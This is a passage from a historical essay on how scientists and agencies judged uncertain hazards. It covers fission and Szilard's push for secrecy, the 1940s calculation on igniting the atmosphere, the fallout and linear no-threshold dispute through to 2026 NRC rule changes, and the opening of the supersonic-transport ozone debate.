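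Szilard was much less of an outsider to nuclear physics than Walter Wagner was to particle physics or Mayor Vellucci to molecular biology. He had taught physics at the University of Berlin, and although he was new to nuclear physics in 1933, within a year he had helped discover what is now called the Szilard–Chalmers effect. His quarrel with Rutherford, and later with Fermi, was mostly a disagreement among physicists, so it is better evidence of how a field treats its own dissenters than of how it treats the public.

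Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, had a better claim to be the neglected outsider. In 1934 she suggested that uranium might be breaking into large pieces in Fermi's experiments, and physicists ignored her. She offered no calculation and did no experiment to test the idea, but others had the equipment to test it and didn't. Badash and colleagues seem to have missed her, since they write that nobody had speculated about splitting heavy elements.

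### Fission and Fermi's ten per cent

In December 1938 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing about 200 MeV. When Frisch told the theorist Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

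Even then, the discoverers did not immediately see a bomb. Frisch didn't think of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen, Christian Møller, suggested one. He then reasoned that it couldn't happen, because if it could, natural deposits of uranium would not still exist. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument about the Large Hadron Collider, but it is weaker, because nature does not purify uranium and stack it among blocks of graphite. (A rich deposit in Gabon did sustain a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago, as French scientists discovered in 1972.)

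Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody had measured in January 1939. The modern figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction needs more than 40% of the neutrons to cause another fission. Szilard, who was living in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject in case the results helped Germany. Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, responded, "Nuts!"

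Szilard later recalled that when he and Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to explain himself, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and when Fermi said ten per cent, Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

Fermi's estimate was reasonable given what he knew, but he was wrong to treat it as a reason to do nothing. Even a 10% chance justified precautions, because holding back a few papers would do very little harm compared with letting Hitler build an atomic bomb. Szilard said that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. They disagreed about how to act on an uncertain danger, and knowing more about neutrons would not have settled that.

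Bohr had other doubts. In February 1939 he worked out that slow neutrons were splitting a rare form of uranium, U-235, which makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. At Princeton that April he argued that nobody could separate enough of it. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. This was a reasonable estimate, since the American project eventually cost $2 billion and needed enormous factories. But Bohr took it as proof that there would be no bomb. That assumed no government would make such an effort, and a nuclear physicist had no special knowledge of what a frightened government would be willing to spend. The technical problem also came to look easier in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of U-235, not tons.

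### The attempt to keep a secret

By mid-March 1939, Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia had both found that fission releases neutrons. German troops had just marched into Prague. Szilard and Teller again pressed Fermi to hold the results back, and after a long argument he said he would accept the majority's wish. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish priority, but asked the journal not to print them yet.

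Joliot's group in Paris had made the same discovery and had already published it. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled to ask the French to delay their next paper, and prominent physicists in Britain and the United States agreed to delay theirs too. Bohr thought the plan might well be hopeless but went along with it.

Weart lists several reasons for Joliot's refusal. Joliot believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that private copies of papers would stay out of German hands and, like Fermi, thought a bomb was many years off. An American news release had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with finding the important neutrons first, which made secrecy look pointless as well as harmful.

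The French paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Within days, German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about uranium, and the physicist George Thomson was urging the British government to act. Joliot had assumed that the Germans already understood the danger, but several of them seem to have acted because of the published number. It is hard to say how long they would have taken to measure it themselves.

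The second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it good for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he agreed after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him too. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940, without any government order, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the journals to send him papers on fission before printing them.

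Szilard had predicted the difficulty in 1935, when he wrote that many people would think action "premature" until it was too late. His years of thinking about chain reactions had not produced a working design, but Wellerstein thinks their real value was in preparing him for 1939, when he could tell at once which of his old ideas fission had made viable.

### How other physicists reacted

Badash and colleagues wanted to know whether Szilard was unusual. They searched letters, notebooks, journals and newspapers from 1939, mainly American ones, and sent a questionnaire to scientists who had lived through that period. They preferred the documents to the scientists' recollections because by the 1980s everyone knew what had happened since.

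Many physicists quickly saw the possibilities of fission. On the night of 25 January 1939, John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible. A few hours later Luis Alvarez showed him the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes Oppenheimer was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons. He was soon talking of bombs. Physicists discussed the possibility in public, and newspapers reported it.

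Badash and colleagues found little thought about what a bomb would mean. They found several scientists who refused to work on weapons, but none who did so in 1939. Most physicists expected that if anyone ever built a bomb, it would be the next generation. They also feared Germany more than fission. Their training taught them to stay close to the data. Badash and colleagues conclude that, outside their own work, scientists have no more foresight than other people.

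The historians also explain why so many experts were wrong before 1939. Optimists and pessimists were arguing about whether physicists could make known reactions more efficient, and almost nobody considered the possibility of a new kind of reaction.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war, physicists inside the bomb project worried about a much worse outcome than Szilard had. According to Nautilus, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that the heat of a fission bomb might make light nuclei fuse. If so, a bomb might set off the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea.

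The fear of a runaway nuclear reaction went back decades. In 1903 Rutherford joked that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe, and in 1922 the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston called the detonation of the oceans too unlikely to take seriously. Neither knew enough nuclear physics to calculate whether such a reaction was possible, but physicists in the 1940s did. The best surviving account of their calculation is a 1946 report by Teller and two others, now known as LA-602.

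For the fire to spread, hot air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Let n be the number of nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre, Q the energy that one reaction releases, and ⟨σv⟩ the average of the target size that each nucleus presents multiplied by the speed at which they meet. The energy gained per second in each cubic centimetre is then

½ n² ⟨σv⟩ Q.

The air loses energy mainly through X-rays, which fast electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without heating the next layer. Both this loss and the energy released by nuclear reactions grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on the temperature.

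Teller and his colleagues chose assumptions that made disaster look more likely. They supposed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, that each reaction would release 17.7 MeV, and that all the energy would stay where it was produced. They then calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. This ratio shrank as the air got hotter but never fell to 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

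A factor of 1.6 is a thin safety margin, but it applied only under conditions that no bomb could come near. The centre of a fission explosion reaches something like 100 million degrees, about a thousandth of the temperature required. The burning region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fast particles from the reactions would escape. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

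*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a fire in the atmosphere to spread. It added that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. This was a sensible response to the problem that a safety calculation may itself be wrong, which Ord and colleagues later put into a formula. But the first test took place in July 1945, a year before the report. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists' earlier calculations had shown that a bomb could not create the necessary conditions.

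### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story probably did not come from a calculation of this kind. In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than risking the end of mankind. According to Buck's article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the result was "slightly less". Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

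In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley revived Compton's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, replied that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan, in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the idea never crossed his mind at the Trinity test.

Bethe had the better case. LA-602 compares two flows of energy and gives no probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived three in a million from that comparison. Compton may have been remembering the highest risk he would accept, and if so, he would have accepted a lot. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, almost none of whom knew that anyone was asking the question, and by Kent's method a three-in-a-million risk to all of them comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

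Bethe had been more cautious in public just after the war. According to *Time*, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that physicists had to examine it in detail.

### Old reactions and new ones

Physicists were right about the atmosphere, and Rutherford was right about proton beams, because in both cases somebody had described a particular process and they knew enough to calculate what it could do. They went wrong when they concluded that because one process would not work, no process would. That conclusion also covers reactions nobody has discovered, and knowing the existing ones well is not much help in predicting those. This knowledge may even have hurt, because physicists had seen nuclei lose only small pieces for forty years and had come to believe that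 nuclei could do nothing else.

Novelists and journalists were not necessarily better forecasters. Wells foresaw atomic bombs, but newspapers in 1903 predicted radium-powered cars. In May 1939 William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of U-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. Someone who predicts every marvel and catastrophe will be right about a few, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

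Some practitioners could name the discovery that would change their minds, which was one useful kind of foresight. In 1934 somebody asked the Soviet theorist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. He said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". This was a much better answer than yes or no, because people could learn from it what to watch for. When Joliot's and Szilard's groups found those neutrons five years later, a government that remembered Landau's remark would have known that the old reassurances no longer applied.

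Rutherford also came to doubt that even an imaginative scientist could usually foresee where a discovery would lead. He said so in a lecture in November 1936 and proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to look out for discoveries that might harm the public.

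## Can an agency judge the hazards of its own programme? Fallout from weapons tests

Rutherford's committee would have looked for dangers in other people's discoveries, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to look for them in its own work. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to build nuclear weapons and also gave it much of the responsibility for protecting the public from their radiation. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, describes these duties as sometimes incompatible.

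The AEC also knew more about the tests than anyone else. It knew how powerful each bomb was, took most of the fallout measurements, and could keep this information secret, so people who wanted to know whether the tests were dangerous mostly had to ask the AEC.

In the early 1950s the AEC began testing hydrogen bombs, which threw radioactive debris into the stratosphere. For up to two years, the debris fell as fallout over the whole world. In March 1954 a test in the Marshall Islands gave severe radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles away. Admiral Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Americans that the extra radiation in the United States was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way".

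### A threshold or a straight line

Strauss was assuming that radiation, like many poisons, has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. For example, a person can take one sleeping pill a night for a month without much harm, but might die from taking all thirty at once. The rival view, now called the linear no-threshold model, is that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose.

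The choice matters most when a tiny dose reaches a huge number of people. Suppose that N people each receive a dose D, and that each unit of dose adds k to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. On the linear model,

expected deaths = k × D × N.

So 100 million people who each receive 0.001 rad will suffer as many deaths as 1,000 people who each receive 100 rads. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. For fallout, the roentgen and the rem are nearly the same size.) If there is a threshold above 0.001 rad, nobody in the larger group dies from the radiation.

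Geneticists expected harm to rise in proportion to the dose, because Hermann Muller had found in the 1920s that mutations in fruit flies rose this way with X-rays. Many doctors expected a threshold below which radiation did no harm, because the body copes with small amounts of most poisons. Neither group had good evidence about small doses in people.

Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), answered Strauss in a speech in 1954. He said there was almost certainly no harmless dose, but that the tests might still be "worth the calculated risk". He wanted the government to admit the risk, whatever it then decided.

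The AEC was reluctant to have this argument in public. In 1955 it kept Muller off the American delegation to an international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, so he could not take part in the discussion. It explained that his paper mentioned Hiroshima, which was not a peaceful use. The AEC objected to the paper's topic but did not dispute the genetics. Muller sat silently in the audience at the session on genetic effects and received a standing ovation.

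### Lewis's four populations

Muller and Sturtevant worried mainly about mutations that parents would pass to their children, which nobody could count for decades. Edward Lewis, a younger fruit-fly geneticist at Caltech, studied leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, because it would appear in the people exposed to the radiation. According to Engineering & Science, Caltech's magazine, he took up the subject after learning at a lunch that some of the physics faculty did not know that low doses might cause cancer.

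In a memo of November 1955, Lewis called it unlikely that leukemia would rise in a straight line with radiation dose, though he thought the assumption useful for discussion. He changed his mind after studying four groups: survivors of the atomic bombs, adults who had received X-ray treatment for an arthritis of the spine, infants who had received it for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. The extra leukemia rose roughly in proportion to the dose, although he had to guess at the radiologists' doses. He estimated two extra cases per million people per rad per year. Someone who received one rad and lived another 60 years would therefore have an added risk of about 12 in 100,000.

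Each group had weaknesses as evidence. The patients were already ill, for instance, and the survivors had been through much else besides radiation. But the weaknesses differed from group to group, so it seemed unlikely that they had all produced the same answer by accident.

*Science* published the paper in May 1957, and Congress asked Lewis to testify in June. He assumed that fallout gave each American 0.001 rad a year. After some 30 years the average person would have accumulated 0.03 rad, and with a population of 172 million the expected toll was

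0.03 × (2 / 1,000,000) × 172,000,000 ≈ 10 deaths a year.

Fallout had not been coming down for that long, so he put the current figure at one to three. He told the committee that this was an "exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, "but, after all, it does correspond to somebody."

He also examined the AEC's safety limit for strontium-90, a fission product that collects in bone because it resembles calcium. He calculated that if everyone in the country carried the permitted amount, there would be 500 to 1,000 extra cases of leukemia each year. Actual levels were much lower, but the AEC had said that this amount would not affect the public.

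### How the critics of Lewis replied

Some of Lewis's opponents answered him with substantive arguments. Jacob Furth, who had studied leukemia for nearly 30 years, argued that the body probably repairs the damage from very low doses. This was the most serious of their objections, because Lewis's data came from doses far larger than those from fallout. Other specialists pointed out that strontium in bone irradiates only part of the marrow, and that shielding part of a mouse can protect it from leukemia. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge, where the government processed uranium for bombs, checked Lewis's calculations and found one small error: Lewis had labelled his 90% confidence limits as 95%.

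Shields Warren, who had directed the AEC's division of biology and medicine, said at the hearings that it was a fair assumption that natural radiation causes some leukemia, but he would not accept it as an established fact. Senator Clinton Anderson then asked him whether the AEC's safe level was also an educated guess. Warren first said no, then admitted it was. Human data supported a threshold no better than they supported a straight-line relation between dose and harm, but the AEC had treated the threshold as correct unless others disproved it.

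Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, said that a wristwatch with a luminous dial was more likely than fallout to give its wearer cancer, and that living in some brick houses added many times more radiation than fallout did. These comparisons were useful to people frightened about their own health. They didn't show how many people would die worldwide, and they ignored the difference between a watch, which people could take off, and fallout, which they couldn't avoid.

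Others replied by questioning the critics' expertise. Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, sat on the AEC's general advisory committee. According to Engineering & Science, he thought Lewis was out of his depth and had him talk to a radiologist, whom Lewis found "unbelievably ignorant" of what radiation could do to genes and cells. In June 1957 President Eisenhower told reporters that scientists outside their own field of competence seemed to be joining the argument, and that it looked almost like an organised affair. Radiologists were not obviously better qualified than Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist, to answer the question in dispute, which was whether radiation causes cancer by damaging genes.

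The AEC still behaved differently from the tobacco companies, which manufactured doubt. Lewis got the unpublished leukemia figures for the bomb survivors through the AEC connections of his department head, George Beadle, and he said the AEC never interfered with his work. AEC officials mostly seem to have believed what they said. They thought the tests were protecting the country from the Soviet Union, which made it easy to treat a few uncertain deaths as if there were none.

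Lewis then joined a committee that advised the Surgeon General on radiation. In March 1959 the committee called the AEC's double responsibility "unwise" and recommended that another body have the final say on protecting the public. Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council that August to set safety standards, though the AEC went on licensing nuclear reactors until 1975.

### Pauling and Teller

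Lewis avoided taking a side on the tests, but Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist with a Nobel Prize, wanted to end them as a first step towards disarmament. On 1 May 1957, after a lecture in Chicago, a reporter overheard him telling a few people that Britain's coming hydrogen bomb test would cause 1,000 deaths from leukemia.

Pauling had taken the number from a draft of Lewis's paper. He assumed that 50 megatons of fission products, spread evenly over the world, would give each person a 5 in a million risk of leukemia. Among 2.5 billion people, that would mean 12,500 deaths. The British bomb was supposed to yield about 5 megatons, a tenth as much, so it would cause 1,250 deaths, or roughly 1,000.

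Libby wrote to Pauling the next day to ask for the calculation, saying that the AEC probably knew more than Pauling about fallout but that nobody there knew as much about leukemia. Asking for the calculation was the right way to respond to a frightening number from an outsider, and Pauling sent it. Lewis privately complained that fallout does not spread evenly. Uneven spread alone need not reduce the total number of deaths, because on the linear model only the sum of everyone's doses matters, and fallout was heaviest around latitude 40° north, where many people live. A bigger error came from the bomb's yield, which Pauling could not have foreseen. It was only about 0.3 megatons, which by his method means about 75 deaths.

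Beadle thought political views were distorting the science on both sides. Caron quotes him as saying that people who believed more weapons would prevent a war tended to disregard the biological hazard, while people who believed the opposite were tempted to use arguments that sounded scientific but weren't.

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Some of the reaction had no bearing on whether strontium causes leukemia. Critics called him everything from a fanatic to a Communist, according to Past Daily's *Meet The Press*. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused.

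Edward Teller, a co-author of the report on igniting the air, had championed the hydrogen bomb and the founding of a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. He debated Pauling live on a San Francisco television station on 20 February 1958. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the occasion as a tangle of expertise and values. Teller argued that the tests protected freedom and that nobody had proved with decent statistics that the small doses from fallout did any damage.

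Teller had gone further in print, writing with the physicist Albert Latter that small doses "need not necessarily be harmful" and might even be helpful, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. A 1962 magazine article by Teller carried a subheading to the same effect. Pauling objected in *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"* that it would mislead readers into thinking that fallout might do them good.

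Teller was right that nobody had measured the harm, but it would have been too small to detect even if Lewis was correct. The United States had about 11,000 leukemia deaths a year, and chance alone changed that number by more than the one to three deaths Lewis expected. The lack of statistical proof was therefore almost no evidence of safety. Teller's argument for the tests did not require such evidence, since, as Sturtevant had allowed, a person could accept Lewis's ten deaths a year and still think the tests worthwhile.

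In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. In 2006 Steven Simon and two colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would eventually cause about 1,800 leukemia deaths in the United States, the same order of magnitude as Lewis's figure. They also estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, most of them treatable. Lewis had warned in 1959 that children were getting this iodine in fresh milk. The 2006 estimates, like Lewis's, rely on extrapolating from higher doses, so they don't independently confirm his model.

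### Gofman and Tamplin

The next warning came from inside the AEC's system. John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, had set up a biomedical research programme at Livermore in 1963 at the AEC's request, and Arthur Tamplin worked for him there.

In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, announced that fallout had killed about 400,000 American babies and fetuses. Tamplin examined the claim and concluded that the number was roughly a hundred times too high. The AEC welcomed this criticism, but Tamplin's estimate still implied about 4,000 deaths. According to Gofman and Tamplin, AEC officials urged Tamplin to publish his criticism of Sternglass without his own estimate, and he refused.

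That autumn the two men estimated that if every American received 0.17 rem a year, the average dose that federal guidelines allowed, there would be about 17,000 extra cancers a year. They soon raised the estimate to 32,000. They wanted the government to cut the permitted dose at least tenfold.

The AEC had a good answer to part of this. Nuclear plants gave the average American far less than a hundredth of 0.17 rem, so nobody expected those cancers to occur. But if no plant needed the full allowance, there was little reason to keep it. In 1971 the AEC proposed that reactor designers keep the dose to people living nearby down to about 0.005 rem a year, but it still rejected Gofman and Tamplin's figures.

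Livermore took away nearly all of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman lost the funding for his chromosome research and left in 1973. Both men called this retaliation. The AEC and the laboratory denied it, citing budgets and priorities. An outsider could not easily tell which was true, but other scientists at Livermore could see what had happened to two colleagues who published unwelcome numbers. By Goldman's condition, later reassurances from the laboratory were less credible, because anyone there who disagreed now had a reason to keep quiet.

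The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the question. The Academy's committee, known as BEIR I, reported in November 1972. It assessed leukemia and cancers of the thyroid, bone, skin, breast and lung separately. The committee estimated that 0.17 rem a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually, most likely 6,000. It thought Gofman and Tamplin had put the risk too high, but it used the linear model as they had and agreed that the permitted dose was "unnecessarily high".

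Their numbers look better now. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's work as a regulator in 1975, recently calculated the effect of receiving 0.1 rem every year. According to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, it found that this raises a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over 70 years the dose adds up to 7 rem, so each rem adds about 0.05%. For the 200 million Americans of 1970, the calculation is

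0.17 × 200,000,000 × 0.0005 = 17,000 deaths a year.

That is above the top of the Academy's range, but the committee had not been careless. Many cancers take decades to appear, and in 1972 only 27 years had passed since the survivors of Hiroshima were exposed.

### Did the geneticists oversell the straight line?

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has argued in many papers that the linear model won acceptance by improper means. In his Nobel lecture in December 1946, Muller said there was no escape from the conclusion that radiation has no safe dose. He did not mention an experiment in which Ernst Caspari had irradiated fruit flies slowly over three weeks and seen no clear increase in mutations. Calabrese found letters showing that Muller had received the results shortly before the lecture.

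Calabrese also examined the genetics panel of a 1956 National Academy review. Its members separately estimated the genetic damage from a given dose. Their estimates differed enormously, and the panel left some of them out, which made the experts appear to agree more than they did. In a 2015 article in *Environmental Research*, Calabrese accused the panel of misleading the public to promote its own view.

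The physicist Jan Beyea replied in the same journal in 2016. He denied that the panel had been corrupt, and argued that later Academy committees had judged the linear model for themselves from data on mice and people instead of copying the geneticists of 1956. He thought regulators would probably have adopted the model in the 1950s anyway. Calabrese acknowledges in his papers that he received funding from the US Air Force and ExxonMobil's foundation, but this does not refute the letters and documents he cites, just as Pauling's politics did not refute his arithmetic.

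Calabrese is right that Muller and his allies spoke with more certainty in the 1950s than their evidence justified. In 1958 William Russell and colleagues at Oak Ridge reported that mice had fewer mutations when they received a dose slowly than when they received it all at once, which the geneticists had not expected. Researchers have since studied some 70,000 children of atomic bomb survivors and have so far found no clear sign of the inherited damage that most worried Muller. Radiation did cause cancer, which he and his colleagues had said less about.

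It doesn't follow that there is a threshold for cancer. Some critics of Lewis point to the Hiroshima figures for 1950 to 1957. Survivors who had been within a kilometre of the explosion had 151 cases of leukemia per 100,000 people per year. The rate was only 1.1 among those between two and three kilometres away, lower than the 3.4 among those farther off. But these last two rates come from 3 cases and 9 cases, in groups of almost equal size. If both groups really had the same risk, the chance that 3 or fewer of the 12 cases would fall in the nearer one is

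(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 ≈ 7%.

So the dip could easily be luck.

Much larger studies have replaced these figures. In 2023 the epidemiologist David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers whose total dose was below 10 rads. The results could still reflect other differences between the workers, such as smoking, although leaving out lung cancer did not remove the increase.

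No study is likely to reach the doses that Lewis and Teller were arguing about. To detect a difference d in the proportion of people who die of cancer, when that proportion is p, a study needs roughly

8p(1 − p) / d²

people in each of two groups. With p at 20% and 0.05% added per rem, a dose of 1 rem requires about 5 million people in each group. Lewis's 0.03 rad from fallout would require nearly 6 billion.

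### The rules in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have long set fixed dose limits and also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limit. ALARA makes sense if every reduction in dose prevents some harm. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, which the order described as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050.

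In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that keeps the linear model because no alternative has enough scientific support. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. The president had invited the NRC to drop the model and the industry would have welcomed the change, so the NRC's decision to keep it is better evidence for the model than a routine endorsement would be.

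But the NRC did propose to abolish ALARA. The dose limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Operators would no longer have to reduce a public dose already below 0.025 rem, and above that they could argue that a reduction would cost too much. The NRC's example of a reasonable price is $5,200 for each rem that one person avoids. If each rem carries a 0.05% risk of death, that is about $10 million per death prevented.

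The NRC expects the proposal to save the industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year in total. At the dollar value the NRC itself places on radiation dose, those savings would disappear if the people exposed received a combined extra 2,000 rem a year. On the linear model, 2,000 rem corresponds to about one additional death.

Specialists disagree about whether doses would rise. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had simply driven doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, doubted that doses near plants would stay so low without pressure from regulators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* supports the NRC's position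 on the linear model but opposes its position on ALARA.

The NRC also argues that ALARA may harm society more than the radiation does, by discouraging nuclear power. That could be true, but it is a judgment about energy policy, and Congress had separated the NRC from the AEC's other work so that the regulator would not also promote nuclear power. The rule was still pending in late August (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories and oversees reactors of its own, had already stopped using ALARA in 2025, without a public rulemaking.

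## What counts as having been right? Aircraft, CFCs and the ozone layer

Edward Lewis's estimate of leukemia deaths from fallout was close to the one government scientists made half a century later, so most people would say he was right. Other warnings are harder to judge. A scientist may identify a real danger but get its size badly wrong, or the best estimate may rise, fall and even change sign over twenty years while governments decide what to do.

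In the 1970s chemists warned that two technologies might thin the ozone layer. One was the supersonic airliner, and the other was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, and absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

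### How a trace gas can destroy ozone

Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom can join another molecule to make ozone:

O₂ + light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Sunlight also breaks ozone apart, but the loose atom usually joins an oxygen molecule and makes ozone again. Ozone is lost for good when a loose atom meets an ozone molecule and the two turn into ordinary oxygen. This is slow without help, but nitric oxide (NO) speeds it up:

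NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Together, the two steps turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The nitric oxide comes out unchanged and can start again, which makes it a catalyst. A few parts per billion of it can therefore control the amount of ozone, although ozone is about a thousand times more plentiful.

Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, explains why chemists were looking for a catalyst. In 1966 B. G. Hunt calculated how much ozone there should be if only oxygen were involved, and got three to four times the measured amount. Hunt thought fragments of water molecules might be destroying the rest, but this depended on two reaction rates that nobody had measured. In 1970 the Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen proposed nitrogen oxides instead.

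### The vote at Boulder

The US government was then paying Boeing to develop a supersonic transport, and planners imagined a fleet of 500. The planes would fly at an altitude of about 20 kilometres and leave water vapour and nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. In 1970 an MIT-sponsored summer study considered the exhaust and stated that the nitrogen oxides "may be neglected".

In early March 1971, James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a congressional committee that water vapour from the planes could reduce ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers. Congressman Silvio Conte dismissed the warning by bringing up McDonald's interest in UFOs, which had no bearing on what ultraviolet light does to skin.

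Later that month a government panel on the aircraft's environmental effects met in Boulder, Colorado. It was mainly concerned with water vapour. Two of the speakers, Park and London, had added nitrogen oxides to their paper as an afterthought. They estimated that the fleet could raise nitrogen oxides from 5 to 27 parts per billion along busy flight routes, and calculated that this would reduce ozone by 1.8%.

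Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, was at the meeting. He was new to the stratosphere but had spent much of his career measuring how fast nitrogen oxides react, which made him an adjacent expert. He moved that the panel recommend that nitrogen oxides be "regarded as potentially an important variable" in the chemistry of the stratosphere. The panel discussed the motion and voted it down.

Johnston noticed that Park and London had used a value for one well-known reaction rate that was 10,000 times too large. In this reaction, nitric oxide takes its extra oxygen from ordinary oxygen molecules instead of from ozone:

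NO + NO + O₂ → NO₂ + NO₂

Sunlight can then split the NO₂, releasing an oxygen atom that forms new ozone. Because the rate was set far too high, nitrogen oxides appeared to produce so much ozone that it hid most of the destruction they caused.

Johnston repeated the calculation with two numbers changed and got a loss of 49%. He corrected the mistake and also used a new measurement by Langley and McGrath, who had found one of the water reactions to be at least 5,000 times slower than Hunt's theory required. Later experiments showed that it was only about ten times slower, so their upper limit on its rate was about 500 times too low. Johnston was right about the mistake, but his 49% estimate did not hold up.

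The panel had a calculation to consider, so it did not simply dismiss the motion. But the motion was only that nitrogen oxides might matter, and there was a good argument for this that did not need a computer model. If nitrogen oxides already caused most natural ozone loss, and the fleet would roughly double the amount of them worldwide, nobody could safely ignore them. By 1980 scientists had measured nitrogen dioxide at many latitudes. Johnston reports that, based on these measurements, nitrogen oxides destroy ozone between 15 and 45 kilometres up at about 60% of the rate at which sunlight makes it. The motion was correct, and the panel should have passed it.

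### Why the estimates kept changing

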